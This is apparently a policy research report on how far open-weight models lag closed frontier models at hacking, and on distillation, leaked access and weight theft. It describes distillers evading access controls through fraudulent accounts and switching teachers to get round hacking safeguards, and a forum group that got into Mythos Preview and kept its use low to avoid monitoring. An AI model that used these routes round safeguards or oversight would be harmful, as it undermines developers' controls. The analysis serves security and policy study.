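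*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study by Lyptus Research, measures the gap by estimating the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to 4o4 AI, the study combined seven existing benchmarks with 291 new tasks, and ten professional hackers helped calibrate how long the work takes people. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex could do half of the tasks that take an expert a little over three hours. For models released since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months. GLM-5, the Z.ai model from February 2026, was 5.7 months behind the frontier, or one doubling, so it could do half of the tasks that take an expert roughly an hour and a half.

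In the Lyptus study, the horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed model, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it could retry its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals ten months of progress, which is more than the gap between open and closed models. If open models gain as much from a bigger budget, a group with enough time and processors could make up for using a weaker model. But GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, which is a reason to doubt that open models always gain as much.

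Put side by side, the hacking measurements from the first half of 2026 look like this:

| Source and test | Open-weight model | Nearest closed match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | (fitted trend) | 5.7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
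| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

None of these tests measures how well a model finds unknown flaws in a large body of code. Epoch AI found no public benchmark for this that the best models hadn't already nearly maxed out. It notes that, according to the startup AISLE, even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that somebody else has found is easier than finding it, so this doesn't prove that small models could have found those flaws themselves. But the lag for finding flaws, which nobody has measured well, may be much shorter than the lag for exploiting them.

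### Kimi K3 finishes the attack once in ten tries

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Its general scores were excellent. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thought it typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though he noticed "some brittleness". The British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking ability within a week of the launch.

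In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview at 57 percent. GLM-5.2's score differed between the two tests, so a test's setup can move a score by a few points.

Even that understates the gap, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. Its highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models reached that level on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never reached it. An attacker can't do much with a browser exploit that gets only two-thirds of the way, so on this test the two open models lacked the ability that most alarmed people about Mythos Preview.

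On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, up from step 11 for GLM-5.2. The most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it a way in.

The gap on this test varies considerably depending on which score is used for the comparison. In the table below, the open model's date is the day its weights were released or were due to be released.

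| Mark on "The Last Ones" | First closed model | First open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets as far as Opus 4.5 on average | Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 204 days |
| Averages 16 steps | Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | 172 days |
| Completes the attack in at least one of ten runs | Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | 111 days |
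| Averages 22 steps | Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | none by 27 July | over 111 days |

The shrinking gaps down the table make open models appear to be catching up faster than they are. Kimi K3 passed two marks on the same day, but closed models had passed them two months apart, so the gap for the later mark is about two months shorter. The last row has no final number.

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. If the runs are independent, a hacker with Kimi K3 would need ten attempts for a 65 percent chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds seven times in ten would give a 91 percent chance after two. Each failed attempt against a real company gives someone another chance to notice, but one success in ten may be plenty for a hacker targeting hundreds of small companies.

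A private test by the security company Irregular pointed in the same direction. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long tasks than GLM-5.2, which had solved no challenges in one of Irregular's suites. On FrontierCyber, a harder suite, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solutions.

### Whether GLM-5.3 is the equal of Mythos

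Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three weeks after the joint test of Kimi K3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model...* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks because it was worried about the model's skill with security flaws, so they came out around 28 August. Anthropic later put the model in the same class as Mythos, and Nathan Lambert agreed that it had crossed the threshold.

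If they are right, the gap between 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 28 August is 143 days, a little under five months. Measured from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had an early version, it is 185 days, or about six months.

"Mythos-class" is a loose term, however. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview had an early internal version and a much stronger one that partners received in April. Across about fifteen hacking benchmarks, the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the April version was far better at writing exploits. AISI's published results also changed with the version. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not finish the simulation built around industrial equipment, but the April version finished it in three of ten runs. Every other model had failed it. An open model could match the early version and still trail the April one by months.

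The stronger model may not have existed on 24 February, in which case the lag for its abilities started between then and 7 April.

The measured gap also depends on the test. CyberGym, one of the benchmarks used for GLM-5.3, has 1,507 old flaws. The model reads a description of each and has to write something that makes the program crash. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, because the best models can nearly always produce a crash of some kind, and Mythos Preview is at the ceiling. A model can therefore match Mythos Preview on CyberGym and be far behind it on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which still separate the leading models. ExploitGym has 898 real flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and ordinary programs, and a model gets credit only if it runs its own code.

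On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored between 21 and 24 percent, Kimi K3 scored 32, and Mythos Preview scored 57. For GLM-5.3 to match Mythos Preview, Z.ai would have had to more than double its score in two months without changing the base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's launch post as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage of training that shapes a finished base model. A gain that large still seems plausible, because Anthropic's jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was at least as abrupt and post-training has produced big gains before.

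The best evidence that GLM-5.3 can do serious exploit work is a real exploit that Epoch AI built with it, a web page that could steal files through Firefox. But that is one exploit from a human-guided project, far short of Mythos Preview's 181. GLM-5.3 seems most likely to match Mythos Preview in some kinds of hacking but not others, so 28 August is the earliest date hackers could plausibly have had an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview.

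If GLM-5.3 was not good enough to match Mythos Preview, a later candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 4 November. It had a higher general score than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5's score in December. If hacking skill comes with general ability, as Anthropic says it did for Mythos Preview, then open models should have had that skill by November. 4 November is 211 days after 7 April and 253 days after 24 February, so the availability lag for Mythos Preview would be seven to eight months, compared with five to six if GLM-5.3 was good enough. The inference from general scores is shaky, because Kimi K3 also had a good general score but never completed an exploit on ExploitBench.

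### Where the measurements go wrong

Most of the known errors make the gap look shorter than it is. The most obvious is that comparisons usually count from a closed model's release. Epoch AI warns that leading laboratories don't always release their strongest models, and Raschka counts only publicly available ones. Counting from the public launch of Fable 5 would put GLM-5.3 80 days behind, compared with 185 days if the count started at the first internal use of Mythos Preview.

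Companies also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. CAISI's software engineering results fit this. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but they scored 42 and 78 percent on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. PortBench is also harder, which would widen the gap by itself, so tuning may explain only part of the difference. CAISI's four-month figure for hacking depends on two public tests, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, so it may understate how far open-weight models trail.

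However, weak testing of the open models makes them look further behind. AISI didn't try to get the most out of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and thinks its setup slightly underestimates them. A hacking group could get more from a model by writing better tools around it, spending more tokens, or retraining the weights on its own past operations. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 by post-training alone, so the published GLM-5.2 was capable of much more than it showed in June. But few groups have Z.ai's skill or hardware, so a sanctioned group could probably gain only modest extra ability this way.

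The gap is also smaller in practice because CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public doesn't get those versions. A hacker with an ordinary paid account gets a closed model whose filters block much of the work, while GLM-5.2 did not refuse once in ten ExploitBench tasks. On the day it came out, GLM-5.2 may have been more useful to that hacker than much stronger closed models.

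The lack of defenders is harder to correct for. "The Last Ones" has nobody on guard, and its designers deliberately included a path to the goal. Both inflate every model's results. It is unknown whether they change the gap between models, though a model that needs more attempts and makes more mistakes would presumably lose more against a watchful opponent. If so, the gap is longer than four to seven months for real attacks on well-run companies, and about the same for the small, badly defended targets the institutes had in mind.

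Sudden jumps by the frontier are the hardest problem, because the gaps in the tables measure how old the matched ability was, and that predicts the next gap only if the frontier keeps a steady pace. Using its collection of hacking benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On the trend, the level that Mythos Preview reached in April 2026 would have been due in November. Open models that stayed four to seven months behind the trend would reach it between March and June 2027, about a year after the announcement. The think tank IAPS arrived at November 2026 by adding seven months to April, without allowing for the jump.

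Later events suggest that a year was too long an estimate of the time others would need to follow. GLM-5.3 had at least some of the ability by August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's general scores suggest that the rest may have come by November. November fits the low end of Epoch AI's interval, since a jump of three months plus a lag of four makes seven months. August is too early to fit, and would mean that Z.ai made a jump of its own within five months of Anthropic's.

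## How much distillation shortens the gap

Chinese companies were already distilling American models when researchers measured how far open-weight models trail frontier models at hacking, so the measured gap of four to seven months already reflects whatever those companies gained from distillation. Without it, the gap would probably be longer by anywhere from almost nothing to six months, though nobody has measured this directly. The size of the effect matters because American laboratories can make distillation harder, but they can do nothing about an open-weight model that has already been released.

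### How a company distils another company's model

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper, in which distillation meant training a model to match the probabilities that a stronger one gives to every possible next word. Outsiders who use a closed model usually see only the words it produced, so they do something simpler:

1. They collect prompts in the skill they want, such as repairing a program.
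2. They send the prompts to the stronger model, the "teacher", and save its answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. They train their own model, the "student", to predict the saved text one token at a time.
4. They may also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts at new tasks, and use the grades as rewards in further training.

In step 3, training lowers this quantity for each saved answer:

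*loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)*

Here p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. The loss is small when the student was already likely to write the same answer. The student picks up the teacher's habits along with its skills, which is why some Chinese models answer that they are Claude when asked.

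Training on a model's reasoning can improve a student model far more than training on its answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on the outputs of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student solved about 1 percent before training, 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on worked solutions. On MATH, a harder set, answers alone brought it to 11 percent, and worked solutions added only 1 to 5 points. A student this small is a poor stand-in for Kimi K3, but the result helps explain why American laboratories hide their models' raw reasoning and why distillers work so hard to extract it. The student also learned something from summaries of the reasoning, so showing customers only a summary reduces what distillers can gain but doesn't eliminate it.

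A small model can't gain all of a stronger model's capabilities through distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, with smaller models that DeepSeek trained on its outputs. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80 percent, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other tasks.

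The developer of the student model still needs computing power, and Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Much of the later work is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeded. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes distilled data as the start of a "long, strenuous process". He thinks it helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little to build on, and that its effect is shrinking as companies do more reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, adds that American laboratories pay very high prices for practice tasks, which their followers, often Chinese, buy later at a steep discount.

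Hacking suits trial-and-error training well because a program can automatically check whether an exploit worked. A laboratory with enough processors and a good collection of known software flaws could improve a model's hacking without a teacher model.

### What the American laboratories reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers as well as to generate them. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through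 payment details, network addresses and other data, some of which matched named staff at the companies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, accused seven companies and gave much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
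| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | none | no count |

The counts cover different periods, so they can't be used as a ranking. They also measure traffic, not how much a student model learned. Moonshot, for instance, secretly used Claude to answer almost 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days, and saved at least some of the replies for training. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks such purchases are harder to stop than direct attacks because the buyer doesn't need an account.

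Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that private companies and researchers around the world have frequently tried to extract Gemini's abilities. In one case, Google found more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign in real time and says it protected the reasoning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a U.S. House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

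Direct replies from the accused companies are hard to find. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, included none. Alibaba did not answer the Chinese state newspaper Global Times after Anthropic accused it in June. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a common industry technique (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian is a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later.

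After American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lack evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Both sides agree that distillation is common, but they disagree about whether the Chinese companies broke rules to do it and how much of their progress it explains.

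### What U.S. agencies and Congress have said and done

In April, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation that let foreign companies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies...* (2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work and said it made development times "significantly shorter", but did not say by how much.

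Parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions, but it couldn't have used them for the original R1.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have affected K3. The dates support his view. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it three days later and was restoring access around 1 July. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so it had at most about two and a half weeks of access. That could have been enough for a last round of fine-tuning, but the data can't have been the basis of the model.

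On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation too (Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In November a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

The government had done much less by then. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it had not put any open-weight developer on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. A month later, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

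Tougher rules might not help much. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a large grey market that sells access to American models in China at 70 to 90 percent below official prices. Its customers include students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies. Some resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations to model makers. Uren expects this market to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban.

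### Did GLM-5.3 learn to hack from American models?

Z.ai is the most important company for this question, because GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model that Anthropic and others put in the same class as Mythos. Graphistry suspected that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was distilled from American models, but this has not been proven. The three U.S. agencies later said that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Z.ai was cleaning up reasoning it had taken from Claude. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so much of that data may have arrived too late to be used in training it.

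The evidence on GLM-5.3 is more specific. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers turned public collections of software flaws into hacking puzzles and had another American laboratory's top model solve them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards against hacking requests spoiled the results, so they switched to models they thought had weaker safeguards.

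Z.ai, quoted by noze, said that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training. Distillation is a kind of post-training, so this doesn't settle whether the model improved through practice or by copying an American model.

Distillation alone probably can't account for all of GLM-5.3's improvement. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. If that includes ExploitBench, CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 implies that GLM-5.3 would score at least 43 percent, ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview scored higher still, but Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Unless the unnamed American model was much stronger than GPT-5.5, GLM-5.3 would then outperform the models it was distilled from, and must have gained some of its ability another way, most likely through its own reinforcement learning.

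Filtering out hacking requests doesn't fully solve the problem either. Anthropic found in experiments that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no numbers, and it has a commercial interest in tighter rules on distillation. Still, the finding fits its account that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvement.

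### How long the gap would be without distillation

No study compares a Chinese laboratory's progress with and without distillation. The closest evidence is an estimate of how much computing power distillation saves, which can be converted into months.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability several-fold. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of how it was trained, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. The results of distilling DeepSeek-R1 look more impressive but depend heavily on the test. They imply a saving of several times on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and of a hundred times or more on MATH. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can close a tenfold gap in computing power across a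 broad range of skills.

Suppose distillation lets a laboratory do the same with *s* times less computing power, and the effective computing power of the frontier grows *g* times a year, counting both more hardware and better methods. Without distillation, the laboratory would match the frontier of an earlier date:

*extra months = 12 × log s ÷ log g*

The growth rates in this table are assumptions for illustration:

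| Saving from distillation | Frontier grows 5× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.2 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 3× | 8.2 months | 5.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 6× | 13.4 months | 9.3 months | 7.2 months |

If distillation gives a threefold saving and growth is tenfold a year, it shortens the gap by nearly six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months in October, so without distillation it would be about a year.

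That is probably too high. The formula assumes that a company cut off from Claude and GPT would have no teacher, but it could learn from strong open models. Lambert points out that the best teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model, not the most capable one. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies without other sources of data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that Chinese progress would not stall. It describes data from frontier models as a very good way to start a model reasoning, but not as the main source of progress.

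The main reason for a higher estimate is that Epoch AI expects much bigger savings for narrow skills than for broad ones. Hacking is narrower than general ability, although writing exploits also draws on coding and long chains of reasoning.

The historical record doesn't show how much distillation shortens the gap. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's general index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. If distillation were the main cause of the narrowing, the gap should have kept shrinking in 2025, when the U.S. agencies say the campaigns were well under way. But the gap might have grown more without them, and SCSP warns that benchmarks can't show how much of a model's ability comes from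 Chinese engineering and how much from copying.

Anthropic's defences offer a better test. At the start of September, it introduced a safeguard with Fable 5.1 that makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1's general score about two months later, so the safeguard caused no obvious delay. But Moonshot may have gathered its data before September. A slowdown in models trained in 2027 would be stronger evidence that distillation had mattered.

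Computing power may matter more than distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow to at least a year, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). No company has given a comparable figure for losing access to American models.

The evidence supports only a rough estimate that distillation shortens the gap by zero to six months, and the lower half of that range is more likely. Those who give distillation most of the credit for narrowing the gap, such as Anthropic, also want tighter controls on Chinese companies, while Lambert, who gives it little, defends open models. The lower estimates are more persuasive mainly because they come with an explanation of what a company would do after being cut off.

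### Why distillation is not a separate route

A distilled model on servers Z.ai controls is no use to Lazarus Group until Z.ai publishes the weights, and the open-weight gap is already measured from that date.

Forecasters can easily count distillation twice. Suppose a forecaster expects an open-weight model to match some closed model in five months, and lists "distillation, three months" as a separate way for hackers to get an equivalent model. Taking the earlier date would give an availability lag of three months. But if Chinese companies need those three months to train a distilled model, and they publish it two months later, the hackers still get it after five. Distillation belongs in the forecast as one reason the open-weight estimate is five months instead of eight.

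Distillation also links the open-weight route to illicit access, because distillers and other customers use the same resellers. If American laboratories shut down many fraudulent accounts, both routes should slow down. Restricting access to a model has a similar effect, since outsiders need to query it before they can distil it.

### Could a state hacking group distil for itself?

In principle, a hacking group could distill a closed model on a small scale. It could download an open-weight model to train and buy access to the closed one through the grey market, where sanctions are no obstacle. It wouldn't need as much data as Alibaba collected. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, while Epoch AI guesses that MiniMax's exchanges with Claude came to 100 billion. A group that wanted only hacking skill could use less, though it would still need processors and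 people who know how to train models.

It is less clear why a group would distill a closed model. The most useful transcripts would show a frontier model writing exploits, which the safeguards on the best models block. Z.ai has far more AI expertise than any known hacking group, and it gave up on Fable 5. A group that used an older, less protected teacher would get abilities that free open-weight models already nearly have. The better reason to fine-tune would be to adapt a model to the group's own targets and tools using records of its past operations, which doesn't require a closed model.

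There is no public evidence that any state hacking group has distilled a frontier model. In 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state groups it tracks, and Anthropic attributes all the campaigns in its two reports to companies. But those companies have links to the Chinese state. The U.S. agencies think Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, SCSP documents state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and the House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex of its report to Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Chinese state hackers may therefore get distilled models from domestic companies, perhaps before the public does. None of this evidence concerns North Korea.

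The lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt large campaigns than small ones. Anthropic looks for repetitive traffic across many coordinated accounts, and a few thousand exchanges about one type of flaw might look like an ordinary security firm's work. A group that bought transcripts from a reseller would leave even less for the laboratories to find.

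## Theft of models and leaked access

Hackers could also get a frontier model without waiting for anyone to publish one. They could steal the weights, or use a closed model on its developer's servers through a false identity or somebody else's access. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but outsiders reportedly used leaked access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

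### Copying a model and borrowing one

| | Stolen weights | Leaked or fraudulent access |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Possible as soon as the model exists, plus time to set it up | Can be the day of release, or earlier |
| Durability | Permanent | Until the developer closes it |
| Scale | As much as the thief's processors allow | No hardware needed, but heavy use stands out |
| Chance that defenders notice | They may notice the theft, but not what the thief does afterwards | The developer receives every request |

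Hardware is the main obstacle for sanctioned hackers who steal a model, because running one the size of Mythos takes many advanced processors. Leaked access avoids this obstacle because the model runs on the developer's machines.

The developer can also end leaked access at any time. On 12 June, for example, Anthropic announced that it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after receiving a U.S. government directive (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). This would have cut off a hacker using Fable 5 under a false name, but not one with a stolen copy.

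Closing an account doesn't take back what the user already has, though. Mozilla said on 21 April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. An intruder with two weeks of access could collect zero-days and keep them for later, though some would become useless as defenders with the same model found and fixed the same flaws.

A thief can keep stolen weights indefinitely, but they give little advantage once an equally capable model is free to download. Suppose a spy had copied Mythos Preview on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first used it. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 about six months later, and Kimi K3.1 Pro a little over eight months later. If either was as good, the theft would have brought the capability forward by six to eight months.

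### The Mythos Preview leak

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and a source who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

The forum was a Discord channel whose members gather information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the users gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that they had access. They got in through the environment of an Anthropic contractor, and someone employed there appears to have helped.

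How the group used the model is less certain. According to the Reuters summary in Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group described its motive as curiosity and had used Mythos regularly but "not for cybersecurity purposes". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group kept to simple tasks to avoid being noticed. If so, the threat of monitoring limited what the group did, but hackers with more reason to take risks might have been less careful.

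Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that the investigation was still under way. Anthropic has apparently published no findings since, so the public doesn't know how many people used the model, when Anthropic shut them out, or whether anyone else got in the same way. The group also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Mythos breached! Unauthorised access raises security concerns* (2026).

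The two-week gap is worrying because developers are supposed to be able to monitor how people use a closed model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access when the story broke. Anthropic may have been monitoring the group by then, but it referred only to "a report" of the access, which suggests that it found out from journalists.

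#### What it means for a lag counted from restricted release

For this group, the availability lag was zero days from the restricted release and 42 days from first internal use. The think tank IAPS expected adversaries to need about seven months, but its forecast was about Chinese models catching up. The leak therefore doesn't refute the forecast, but defenders can't use the forecast to estimate how soon adversaries could gain these capabilities by any route.

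Lazarus Group might have been able to do the same. As far as anyone knows, the people involved were hobbyists with no government backing. They had a contact inside the right contractor, and North Korea already places workers in American companies under stolen identities. But the hobbyists needed luck, and a group that asked Mythos Preview for exploits all day would have been easier to spot.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had the model, and he thought thousands of people in them probably had access. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *q* of letting an outsider in, then

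*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

Among 2,000 people, the chance of a leak is 86 percent if one person in a thousand would leak, 18 percent if one in ten thousand would, and 2 percent if one in a hundred thousand would. So Lindner is right if careless or disloyal people are at all common, but the result depends almost entirely on their share, which nobody has measured.

Lindner went further and said that if a random forum had got in, China had already done so. That doesn't follow, because a talkative contractor is likely to tell friends with the same hobby, whereas a Chinese intelligence officer would have to find the contractor first. China does have far more people looking, so Lindner may still be right, but he offered no evidence. The closest thing to evidence is the White House's reported suspicion in June about a China-linked group, which was thinly sourced.

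### How well the laboratories protect weights

RAND's five security levels describe the strongest attacker that a laboratory's defences should stop. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, reproduces them in a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might develop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical budget | Time and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | several days |
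| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 | several weeks |
| 3 | Leading criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | up to $1 million | several months, about 10 experienced people |
| 4 | State-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | up to $10 million | a year, about 100 people |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | up to $1 billion | several years, about 1,000 people |

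Lazarus Group belongs at level 4. It could easily afford the budget that level 5 assumes, but it probably lacks the decades of infrastructure that level also assumes. A laboratory's level 3 defences are therefore not designed to stop it.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to publish ratings of themselves on this scale. In the most recent outside assessment, Brianna Rosen judged that neither company had fully reached level 3. If she is right, a serious criminal gang or an insider might be able to steal a model. An insider could be an unhappy employee or a North Korean worker hired under a false name.

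Dean expected the laboratories to be slow mainly because of insiders. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading laboratory could work with the weights day to day, and that 0.5 percent of important staff were already passing information to the other side. He based that share on how common spies were in the Manhattan Project and expected it to peak at 1 percent in 2026. One percent of 1,000 people is ten spies, but that number comes from the analogy, not from evidence inside the companies.

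#### The 2025 forecast against events

Dean published the forecast in April 2025, which leaves a year and a half of events to check it against:

- He expected leading American laboratories to stay at level 2 until 2026 and reach level 3 that year. Rosen's remark suggests that they were close but a little behind.
- He expected Chinese models to stay about six months behind until early 2027. That was nearly right for the middle of 2026. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had brought the gap down to two or three months on a general index.
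- He expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026. There was no clear sign of this by November, when Moonshot was still publishing weights under its own name.
- He modelled China stealing an American laboratory's best model in early 2027. It's too early to say whether that was right.

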